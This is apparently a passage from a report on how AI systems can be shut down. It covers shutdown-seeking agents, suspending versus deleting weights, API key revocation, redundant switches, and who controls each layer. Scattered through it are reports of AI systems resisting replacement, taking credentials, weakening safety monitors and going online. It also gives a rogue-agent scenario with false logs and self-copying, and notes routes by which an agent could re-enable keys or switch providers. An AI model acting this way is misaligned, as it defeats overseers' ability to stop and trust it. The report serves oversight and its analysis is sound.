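- The designers have anticipated the dangerous ability, so that 7 really is enough to get out.
- They test a model between 7 and 10, say at 8, before building anything stronger.
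- That model leaves the sandbox and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger models.

If all four conditions hold, nobody ever builds a model that scores 10. But if one model scores 6 and the next scores 11, the developers get no warning. If they respond to the shutdown at 8 by strengthening the inner sandbox, they also remove their own safeguard.

Conitzer himself raises most of the objections. An AI that wants to be off might destroy a great deal to make sure of it, or first create other AIs to check that it stayed off. It might also delay shutdown while it arranged favorable conditions. An AI whose goal is to press the button may find a way to press it without being shut down, while one whose goal is to be shut down may choose a worse method than the button. The goal could therefore be to shut down by pressing the button, but it is hard to train a goal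 that precisely, and a model could pass every test and still act differently elsewhere. The opposite danger is that society comes to depend on a very capable AI that one day works out how to turn itself off.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) identifies another way the training can go wrong. An agent trained to seek shutdown may learn to value the steps toward it for their own sake, because those steps help it shut down. If the agent values being off at 1 and each step toward the button at 0.1, more than ten such steps are worth more to it than shutting down, so it walks back and forth near the button indefinitely instead of pressing it.

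Requiring developers to stop after a warning looks like the weakest of the four. OpenAI's quick return to testing after the July 5 stop is a bad precedent. Conitzer presents the idea as one tool to use with others, and the present arguments don't support relying on it alone, so an operator who tried it would still want a breaker.

### Suspending or deleting

If the weights survive a shutdown, the shutdown can be temporary. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) bases a legal argument on the difference between an off-switch, which reversibly suspends the system and stores its weights and current state, and a kill switch, which destroys the system.

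Opponents of legal rights for AI, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worry that such rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon don't think that current language models qualify as persons, and they don't recommend building systems that would. But if the law ever recognized an AI as a person, they expect the AI would have a right to continued existence, which deletion would violate. Suspension would restrict only its liberty, as quarantine and involuntary commitment already do to people for public safety. A suspended AI may lose less than a person in quarantine, because it experiences nothing while it is off and doesn't age.

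Courts that weigh competing rights generally look for the least restrictive measure that works, so suspension is easier to justify than deletion if it is enough to protect people. Alexander and Simon imagine a trusted monitoring system, itself not a person, that suspends an AI when the AI shows published signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and a representative chosen in advance would speak for the suspended AI. Reviews would continue at regular intervals, and the government might have to show each time why the AI should stay off. Alexander and Simon concede that without these reviews, a suspension that never ends is equivalent to deletion.

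They also expect the guarantee to make shutdown easier, because an AI that believes it will be restarted has less to lose by complying than one that expects to be destroyed. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of restriction with deletion gives this some support, though not for agents that resist in order to finish a task.

Anthropic has already promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). One reason is safety, because some Claude models took misaligned actions in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company also cites research, users who value older models and, most speculatively, the models' welfare. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz called these steps "beyond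 anything I've seen at other AI labs."

Alexander and Simon cite Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights as a working example of suspension, but their proposal would also preserve a system's state. Anthropic promises to keep the weights and a report that includes an interview with the model, not the state of every agent that was running. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the commitment, calls it a good precedent but questions how much preservation achieves directly.

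A company can retire a model without shutting it down. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but still offers it to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. When a company says it has "retired" a dangerous model, it is worth asking whether people can still use it.

The legal argument depends on the claim that a suspended system poses no risk to others, which is true of a file that nobody can read. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom objects that keeping a very dangerous model's weights could be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or another AI system could copy them out. In that case, he thinks, Anthropic shouldn't honor its promise to keep them.

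Encryption partly resolves this disagreement. A developer could encrypt a suspended model, store it offline, and split the key among several holders, as Petrie proposes for chip licenses. Restarting the model would then require several people's consent, and a thief who stole the file would also need the key. Suspending first makes sense in nearly every case, because staff can delete a suspended model later but can't recover a deleted one. The exception is a model so dangerous that its owner can't trust the storage, in which case the owner should also consider whether it has missed any copies.

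## Cutting access at the API gateway

A company can stop people from using a model by refusing their requests at the API gateway, while leaving the model's weights readable and its servers running. Refusing requests is easy to reverse and can be as narrow as blocking one program. However, it has no effect on the many uses of a model that don't go through that gateway.

### From request to refusal

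The gateway checks each request's API key, a secret string that identifies the customer. It also checks whether the key has permission for the request and whether the customer is within its usage and spending limits. If the request passes these checks, the gateway selects the version of the model that will answer. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists code 401 for a revoked or expired key, 403 for a missing permission and 429 for a customer over its rate limit.

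These steps let the provider stop traffic in several ways:

| What the provider stops | How | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| One key | Deactivates the key | Every program that uses the key |
| One customer | Suspends the account | All of that customer's programs and staff |
| One capability | Blocks requests that a classifier flags | Anyone whose request looks similar, including harmless users |
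| One model | Refuses requests for that model | All its users, though they can switch to other models |
| A faulty version | Sends requests to an older version | All its users, who get different answers but keep the service |
| All traffic | Refuses every request | Every customer |

Some of these stops don't need a person to trigger them. Anthropic rejects further requests once a customer's usage reaches a spending limit they have set, so a runaway agent will stop when its budget is gone.

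### An agent that calls the model at every step

Suppose a shop uses an agent to reorder stock. At each step, the agent's program sends the model a record of the work so far, the model replies with one action, and the program carries it out. Each step takes 20 seconds, and the program spends 15 of them waiting for the model. At noon, a manager deactivates the program's API key, five seconds after the program sent its eighth request.

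The gateway had already accepted that request, so the reply may still arrive ten seconds after noon. If the reply is an order for 400 crates, the program places the order. At 12:00:15 the program sends its ninth request, which the gateway rejects. An error can interrupt a reply that arrives in pieces, but Anthropic doesn't list a deactivated key as a cause.

Once access is cut, the agent can't decide on anything new, but much of what it set up remains. If it scheduled an ordinary script to reorder stock at midnight, the script will run, because it doesn't need the model. The program still has the login for the supplier's account, and suppliers may act on emails it has already sent. The manager has to cancel the script, revoke the login and contact the suppliers separately. TechTarget's guide to AI kill switches describes a "hard stop" that revokes the agent's keys and also ends its network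 connections and running software.

Lowering the agent's rate limit would be a poor substitute for deactivating its key. Anthropic's standard software for calling its models retries a rate-limited request twice by default, so the agent might only slow down.

### Deleted keys that still work

Deactivating a key can take longer than the manager expects. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports tests in which deleted keys still worked for up to about 23 minutes. The keys can give access to Google's Gemini models and other services. The deletion reached Google's servers gradually, so some refused a key within seconds while others kept accepting it. In 23 minutes, the shop's agent could take 69 more steps. Google told users that deletion was immediate and at first declined to fix the problem, but on May 22, 2026, it reopened the report as a top-priority bug.

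Some OpenAI customers can encrypt their data with an encryption key they hold themselves, which also gives them control over models they have fine-tuned on that data. According to OpenAI's *EKM KMS key lifecycle*, revoking the key takes effect within an hour, after which the customer can't use its earlier fine-tuned models.

Removing the employee who set up an agent may not stop the agent. Anthropic's *Admin API* distinguishes several types of key. A personal key stops working when its owner leaves the organization, but a workspace key keeps working after its creator leaves. A service account key, which identifies a program instead of a person, also keeps working until someone archives the account. An operator therefore needs a record of which agent uses which key. Giving each agent its own key also helps, because deactivating a shared key stops every agent that uses it.

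An expiring key can serve as a dead-man's switch if a person has to approve each replacement, but the organization has to set this up beforehand. Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy* describes a setting that limits how long new keys last but doesn't change existing ones. Turning it on during an emergency wouldn't stop an agent that already has a key.

### A model withdrawn in an evening

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented use of a gateway to stop a whole model. Anthropic received the US government's directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It posted a notice of the suspension about three and a half hours later, at 8:50 p.m., according to a copy kept by the monitoring service IsDown (*We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*,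 2026). The notice doesn't record when the last request got through.

The directive barred only foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. An API key doesn't reveal its user's nationality, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A gateway can block a particular group only if the provider can identify its members. The suspension came three days after the models' release, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people."

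Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the disruption, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration among companies that used the two models. Only a few trusted partners had received Mythos 5, for defending computer systems, and some US organizations regained it after the government approved their access on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platform the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. EU law also allows regulators to order a model's withdrawal.

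The checks that let an operator shut off access can also block users by mistake. On July 17, users could not select Fable 5 for 71 minutes because Anthropic's systems wrongly required them to have usage credits, according to the status log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026).

### Going back to an older model

Sending requests to an older version of the model lets customers keep working, so a provider has less reason to hesitate than it would with a complete shutdown. OpenAI switched back to an older version in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that encouraged users' anger, doubts and impulsive actions, and raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

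OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and monitored its use over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. OpenAI doesn't say how many users were affected.

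The trigger was partly responsible for the delay before the rollback. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behavior was "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it after its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. A rollback also requires an older version that is safe and still available. OpenAI had one because the latest update had introduced the fault.

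Anthropic uses a similar method to block one capability of Fable 5 while keeping the rest of the model available. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. When they block a request, Anthropic sends it to the older Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The June directive followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

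This kind of stop requires recognizing a request's purpose, which is harder than checking an API key. Users can sometimes trick the classifiers, and Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. The new classifier interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often than the old one. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work.

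### Traffic that bypasses the gateway

A provider's production gateway doesn't cover training and testing inside the company. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident were running in internal evaluations, so suspending customers' accounts would not have stopped the agents.

The same model may also be available through other companies' clouds, each with its own gateway. On June 12, Anthropic had to ask Amazon Web Services (AWS) to revoke access to the two models for all users in all regions. AWS posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's, according to the copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The cloud companies also had to restore access separately. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return to its own platform on July 1, but promised only that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible.

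The part of Anthropic's Admin API that lists and deactivates keys isn't available on Claude Platform on AWS, so an emergency script that a customer wrote for Anthropic's own platform wouldn't work there.

A private deployment can leave the developer unable to shut the model down. After Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, the department designated the company a supply chain risk, partly on the theory that Anthropic might disable the model during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) rejected that theory. On the undisputed evidence, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model after supplying it to the department or its main contractor.

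Narrower controls are missing there too. The government version of Claude has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The company's limits on use are purely contractual. A rollback also depends on the customer, because the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use. This arrangement reassures a customer who fears the developer will switch off the model at a bad moment, but it also keeps the developer from helping if the model becomes dangerous.

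The customer can still stop using the model. In late February and early March 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, several cut off their own staff. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a service it provides to other agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks. The Department of War gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. That deadline suggests how much work it can take to remove a model that other systems depend on, though it doesn't show how fast the offices could have switched the model off in an emergency. On March 26 a court temporarily blocked the orders against Anthropic, and in August it ruled largely in the company's favor.

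Open-weight models don't depend on the developer's gateway. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because ChatGPT ran on its own servers. A commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model in the same way.

### Perceive, influence, route around

The agent's program can easily detect a refusal because the gateway sends it an error code. The model can't detect the refusal at that moment, since it runs only when a request reaches it. It could detect the refusal later if the program resumed and included the error in its record of the work. Anthropic also offers organizations automatic notices of enforcement action against their users, so an agent with access to those notices could detect a suspension. The companies' public documentation doesn't make clear whether an older model can detect that it has taken over a request from a newer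 one.

An agent normally can't influence the gateway, which runs on the provider's machines and outside the agent's permissions. The usual exception is an agent that a customer has given administrative rights. For example, Glama lists a tool called *update_api_key* that lets an agent deactivate Anthropic API keys. An agent could use it to cut off other programs, but a person has to turn a key back on through Anthropic's website.

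Anthropic's own interface is less restrictive. *Update API Key* includes "active" among the statuses an administrator can set, so an agent with an administrator's credentials might be able to reverse a shutdown. Anthropic limits this risk in one setting by refusing key changes from Claude sandboxes with restricted network access. The Admin API also can't create new keys, but an agent that already has a spare key wouldn't need a new one.

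An agent cut off at the gateway may be able to continue simply by calling another provider's model. After the June withdrawal, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find any software that called the suspended models and consider disabling or rerouting it (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*). Many customers would want an automatic fallback to keep working through outages, but it would also keep a misbehaving agent running. The agent's program has the record of its work, so a new model could continue from the last completed step.

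Users who lose access to a model may be able to do the same harm with a replacement. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerability-finding tasks that had prompted the June directive and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore didn't make those tasks much harder for anyone with access to a substitute.

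An agent needs a network connection and usually an account to reach another provider's model. The OpenAI agent that got online on September 20 had already sent questions to an outside chatbot, though it was not trying to survive a shutdown. An operator can prevent this by blocking the agent's network access to other model providers, as Homeland Security's firewall was meant to do for Anthropic's tools. The block won't stop an agent from using an open-weight model stored on its own machine.

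## Whether several shutdown points fail independently

No single shutdown point covers every case, so an operator may want several. For example, a circuit breaker can serve as a backup to the orchestrator, but only if it still works when the orchestrator fails.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several safeguards at once, such as a flood that ruins a pump and the spare beside it. Such failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that rely on backups, according to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal Nuclear Safety. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission lists the causes that reactor designers should look for: flaws in design or manufacture, mistakes in operation or maintenance, natural and human-caused events, and knock-on effects from other failures in the plant.

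### Two switches and a shared cause

Suppose an operator has two switches, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in every 10,000 times they are needed.

Now suppose that a tenth of each switch's failures come from a cause that disables both. Each switch's 0.01 then splits into 0.001 from the shared cause and 0.009 from its own faults. Both switches fail if the shared cause occurs or if each happens to have a fault of its own:

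0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

That is about once in 925 demands, more than ten times as often as with independent switches. The table shows results for other arrangements, calculated by the same method.

| Arrangement | All switches fail about once in |
|---|---|
| One switch | 100 demands |
| Two switches, independent | 10,000 |
| Two switches, a tenth of failures shared | 925 |
| Three switches, a tenth of failures shared by all | 1,000 |
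| Two switches, a hundredth of failures shared | 5,050 |
| One switch and a worse one that fails once in 20, independent | 2,000 |

Adding a third switch with the same weakness helps far less than removing most of the causes of failure that the switches share. A poor backup that has nothing in common with the main switch is also better than a good one that shares a tenth of the main switch's failures.

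Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about methods for training AI systems to be safe. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, all ten would fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method that fails under different conditions from the others.

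### When an opponent chooses the failures

These figures assume that failures happen at random, but an opponent chooses which failures occur. Suppose both switches accept the same password. Staff might leak it by accident once in 20 years, which would hardly change the figures. An intruder who steals it can disable both switches within minutes, and the table can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

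Against an opponent, it is more useful to assume that something, such as a password or a network, is already compromised and count the shutdown points that still work. The operator should also require evidence that those points are independent. A proposed US Federal Aviation Administration rule for aircraft treats any set of occurrences as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent.

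### Safety controllers in process plants

In a chemical plant, an ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures within their normal range, and a separate safety instrumented system shuts the process down automatically. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets the rules for these safety systems in its standard IEC 61511.

The first edition of the IEC's safety standard (2003), since replaced, required the ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system, unless the control system also met the standard. Designers also had to assess the independence, diversity and physical separation of the plant's layers of protection, and look for causes that could disable several of them. For example, the same material might clog both a relief valve and the safety system's sensors. The control and safety systems could share a sensor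 or valve only if an analysis showed the risk was acceptable. The standard also called for a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that operates the valves without going through the safety system's computer.

A note in the standard defines adequate independence to mean that neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. By that test, an AI agent that can edit a machine's ordinary software must not be able to disable the off-switch by doing so.

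In the 2017 Triton attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, intruders reached the safety controllers over a network. The controllers were separate devices from the ordinary control system, but that didn't protect them from someone who could connect to both.

Safety systems are now more often networked with control systems. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, notes that older safety systems typically had no connection to the control system, while integrated designs are increasingly common. Designs that run both on the same controller are still rare.

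### Flight termination on rockets

A flight termination system stops the thrust of a rocket that has become dangerous, and often breaks the rocket up. US test ranges use the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025). It requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, with 95 percent confidence, and no single fault may disable the system.

The standard's usual solution is to install two sets of equipment, each with its own power source, cables and connectors. Redundant parts must be structurally, electrically and mechanically separate, and placed on the rocket so that damage to one doesn't stop the other from working. Where feasible, they face in different directions. A single software fault must not disable both sets.

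The termination system must keep working when any other system on the rocket fails, so it needs its own main power source. It may share a connection needed to arm it, send data or shut down an engine. Sharing anything else requires approval from range safety officials. Passive parts, such as antennas, don't need duplicates.

For some remotely piloted aircraft, the ordinary control link can serve as the second way to end a flight. In that case, the independent termination system takes priority over the link, which must not be able to override it or cause it to fail. A separately administered control plane would need the same priority over an AI cluster's orchestrator.

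US federal rules for commercial launches used to contain similar requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 417* (2008) required separate redundant parts and independence from the rocket's other systems. According to the FAA's *Legacy Regulations*, Part 417 was removed from the code on March 10, 2026, and launch operators must now follow Part 450.

### Two ways to stop a reactor

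The CNSC requires a reactor to have two separate, independent and diverse means of shutdown. To count as independent, they must share no components. If both act inside the core and can't be completely separate there, the designer should show that their parts outside the core are.

Diversity means that the two systems work on different principles. In water-cooled reactors, one system normally inserts solid rods and the other injects a liquid, both of which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The designer should also consider using different sensors and logic for each system. In most cases, at least two different physical measurements must be able to trigger a shutdown.

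Even with these precautions, the CNSC doesn't assume complete independence. Each safety system must fail less than once in 1,000 demands, so two independent systems at that limit would fail together once in a million. The target for the shutdown function as a whole is once in 100,000, partly because the two systems may still have something in common. That target allows slightly under 1 percent of each system's failures to have a shared cause, calculated by the method used for the switches, compared with 10 percent in the earlier example.

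### What the layers of an AI system share

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the components most likely to fail together are usually similar in features such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. A breaker, a BMC and an API gateway have little in common as devices, but the same people, accounts and networks may control all of them.

| What the layers may share | What its loss could disable | Past example |
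|---|---|---|
| Administrator credentials | Every shutdown point that accepts them | In July 2026, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool and its cloud identity service |
| Management network or servers | Every command that has to pass through them | In December 2024, overloaded control servers locked out OpenAI's engineers |
| Monitoring data | Every trigger that relies on the data | In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened its safety monitoring |
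| Software supplier | All products that contain the supplier's code | A flaw in AMI's BMC software affected servers from four brands |
| Staff | Every shutdown that waits for their decision | In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue |

Suppose a company can stop a model through its orchestrator, its baseboard management controllers (BMCs), the key server for the weights or a circuit breaker that staff open by hand. The first three all check logins against one company directory. If an agent gains control of the directory, only the breaker is sure to work, so the company has one dependable shutdown point instead of four. Moving the BMC logins to separate accounts that the directory can't change would give it a second.

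Buying from different manufacturers doesn't guarantee diversity. A company that bought servers from both HPE and Lenovo could have had the same AMI flaw in all of them. The CNSC warns designers to check supposedly diverse equipment for subtle similarities like this.

Duplicating a system doesn't make it independent either. Ed Marszal, on a podcast from the safety consultancy Kenexis, insists that keeping a plant control system on hot standby does not provide redundancy. A standby copy of an AI cluster's control plane would not be independent of the original if it accepted the same accounts and received the same bad settings. Even the thousands of switches that Petrie proposes for a single chip share a signing key.

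The rule about different measurements in reactors could also help protect the trigger in an AI system. One monitor could read the model's written reasoning while another measured traffic at a network device outside the cluster. An agent that disabled the first monitor wouldn't automatically escape the second.

### What separation costs

Diverse equipment makes operation, maintenance and testing more complicated, and the backup may be less reliable than the main system. The CNSC therefore requires reasonable assurance that diversity brings an overall benefit.

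Separation can also slow the response. If staff no longer trust the cluster's own controls, they have to log in to another system with different accounts, and perhaps wake a different team. Rocket ranges plan for such delays. According to the Range Commanders Council, most ranges accept up to 250 milliseconds between the termination command and its effect. Planners add to this the time taken by tracking, displays, the safety officer's reaction and the radio link, because the rocket may be flying toward people the whole time. Extra delay can restrict the flight paths the range allows.

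Similarly, an AI operator whose backup shutdown takes 20 minutes could make up for the delay by limiting how much an agent may spend, copy or delete in that time.

Adding switches also makes false stops more likely, and accidental power-offs are already a worry in data centers. Canada's CANDU reactors reduce this risk by giving each shutdown system three independent channels and requiring two of them to detect a problem before the system stops the reactor. Suppose each channel gives a false alarm on one day in 100. A system that acted on any single alarm would stop the reactor by mistake on about 3 days in 100, while one that needed two would do so about once in 3,400 days. But the system will miss a real emergency if two channels fail. An operator could use three AI monitors in the same way, but if they were built on the same model, they might all make the same mistake.

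### Testing without stopping the service

A switch that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing, which the FAA calls a latent failure. Suppose a switch breaks once every four years on average. If staff test it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months, and the switch is out of order roughly 12 percent of the time. Monthly tests reduce that to about 1 percent, the failure rate in the two-switch example.

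A test has to cover the whole shutdown path, because one part can work while a later part fails. In OpenAI's failed shutdown of September 20, the alarm worked and a staff member acknowledged it, but the automatic stop that should have followed didn't happen. The CNSC requires reactor designs to allow periodic testing from the sensor through to the actuator.

Operators can test much of the path on a live service by sending the monitor a simulated alarm and checking that the command reaches the actuator. The Range Commanders Council requires flight termination equipment to accept simulated signals for this purpose. If staff disconnect part of an autonomous system's tracking equipment for a test, they must retest the connection afterward.

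Tests like this often need a bypass that keeps the actuator from acting, and if someone forgets to remove the bypass, the operator's switch won't work. The IEC standard recommends an alarm that stays on while a bypass is active, and it requires a key lock or password on bypass switches.

Only a real stop proves that the actuator works, but staff can test one machine at a time. They direct users' requests away from a server, let a test alarm switch it off through its baseboard management controller (BMC), and then return it to service. At ten servers a night, a company with 500 servers would test them all in 50 nights. If a shutdown requires votes from more than one channel, staff can trip a single channel on purpose without stopping the system.

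Tests shouldn't weaken the protection they check. In the CNSC's example, a reactor must still be able to shut down with one control rod out for testing and another stuck, and staff may not test any more rods until the first is back. An AI operator could follow the same principle by never taking both shutdown paths for the same machines out of service at once. It also helps to have different people test the two paths on different days, since one technician who repeats a mistake could disable both.

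These tests find broken equipment but don't reveal whether an agent could defeat a working shutdown path. To learn that, the operator needs testers who try to block a shutdown using only the agent's permissions.

A full emergency power-off (EPO) is the hardest shutdown to test because it stops everything in the room. An operator with a second site can move the work there first, but the easiest time to test the EPO is before the room serves any customers.

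## Who can operate each shutdown point

A shutdown point is useful only to someone with the access and authority to operate it. Several companies usually share control of the layers beneath an AI system, and an official who wants the system stopped may control none of them.

### Strong switches in other people's hands

The table shows a typical division of control. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, develops models, designs accelerators and runs data centers.

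| Party | What it can operate itself | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Company using an agent | The agent's program, keys and accounts | The model and everything beneath it |
| Developer | Its own API gateway and its own copies of the weights | Copies on other companies' machines |
| Cloud company | The orchestration layer and its own gateway | Copies in other clouds |
| Data center operator | Breakers and the EPO, plus the BMCs if it owns the servers | Other buildings |
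| Chipmaker | The key that signs new firmware | Chips that are already running |
| Licensing authority, if one existed | Renewal of chip licenses | Chips made without the licensing mechanism |
| Utility | The grid connection | The site's batteries and generators |

Suppose an AI assistant starts canceling a hospital's appointments at two in the morning. A software vendor supplied the assistant, which calls a developer's model through a cloud company, and the servers are in a building that a fourth company owns. The building's emergency power-off (EPO) would stop those servers within seconds, but the hospital's night technician doesn't know where the building is and has no right to enter it. But the technician can revoke the assistant's login to the appointment system, which stops the cancellations even though the model keeps running.

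According to TechTarget, companies that buy AI products are asking vendors for their own way to stop these products, because they can't shut down software that runs on someone else's machines. Large companies don't always know when a vendor has turned on an AI feature.

Developers lose control of the copies of a model that they hand over. Anthropic withdrew two models from all its users in one evening, but a court found that the company could not shut down the version of Claude it had supplied to the Department of War.

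### Six rungs

A government would have to work through these same companies. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether US authorities could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped the control of its deployer (the company that put it to use). It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law.

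The paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder:

| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect networks voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts or keys that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
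| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the AI | Network carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centers | One missed connection is enough to keep it online, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

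Grid disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response. Colgan and colleagues already see signs of trouble with the first two steps. In tests, agents may have shown they can get around monitoring, and they have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

Officials would need the sixth rung only if the others failed, which could happen in four ways. The developer might be unwilling to act. It might be unable to act because the AI is acting on its own. The AI might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people might not agree in time that they had lost control. These failures aren't independent, because a capable AI system could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge.

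### A rogue agent on rented machines

Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's closed model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a shared data center. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines.

Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of its access. Then it starts collecting payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent supplies false logs.

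The second and third shutdown points have failed here. Nobody can revoke credentials they don't know about, and the developer cannot shut the agent down. Cutting the power might still work, because the agent runs on hardware that people can identify. Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderate danger. They expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened.

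The white paper sets aside agents that can re-establish themselves elsewhere faster than people can detect them and issue an order. Cutting the power is unlikely to work against those agents. This is a big exception, since Colgan and colleagues think that some agents can already move rapidly to almost any device. Even the agent in their scenario has access to several hundred organizations. A power cut would stop it permanently only if it lacked suitable hardware there or a copy of its own weights.

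### Why officials couldn't cut the power quickly

The paper identifies five ways a shutdown order can fail, including difficulty finding the machines, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty about who may enforce what. The machines are hard to find partly because running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could host an escaped system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those where it was trained.

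The main obstacle to cutting power to a rogue AI is legal, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). The rules for the grid don't provide for the sudden disconnection of an industrial facility, or for a program in one building that endangers people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

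The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes section 202(c) of that act, which gives the Secretary of Energy certain emergency powers over the temporary operation of the electricity system. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that orders under this section have generally let generators run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps. These orders have usually been meant to maintain the power supply, so they offer little precedent for cutting off one customer because of what its computers are doing.

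Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route to a shutdown if the companies involved won't act, and grid disconnection a weak fallback at best. A court order to the data center operator would probably achieve more than one to the utility, because the operator can also turn off the batteries and generators.

The white paper describes the problem without proposing a new law. It criticizes current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how anyone would carry out that decision.

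### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most direct US proposal is H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. The details below come from a draft dated July 13 that Lieu's office posted.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system and offer it to others, if they and their affiliates together earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

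Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce answers
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

When writing the detailed rules, the department would also consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability or moving work to an earlier version.

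The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the four actions, acting through the director of CISA and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. This could be sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI system hiding something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, a loss of control in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Most of these don't require anyone to have been harmed, so the Secretary could act on some early signs of danger.

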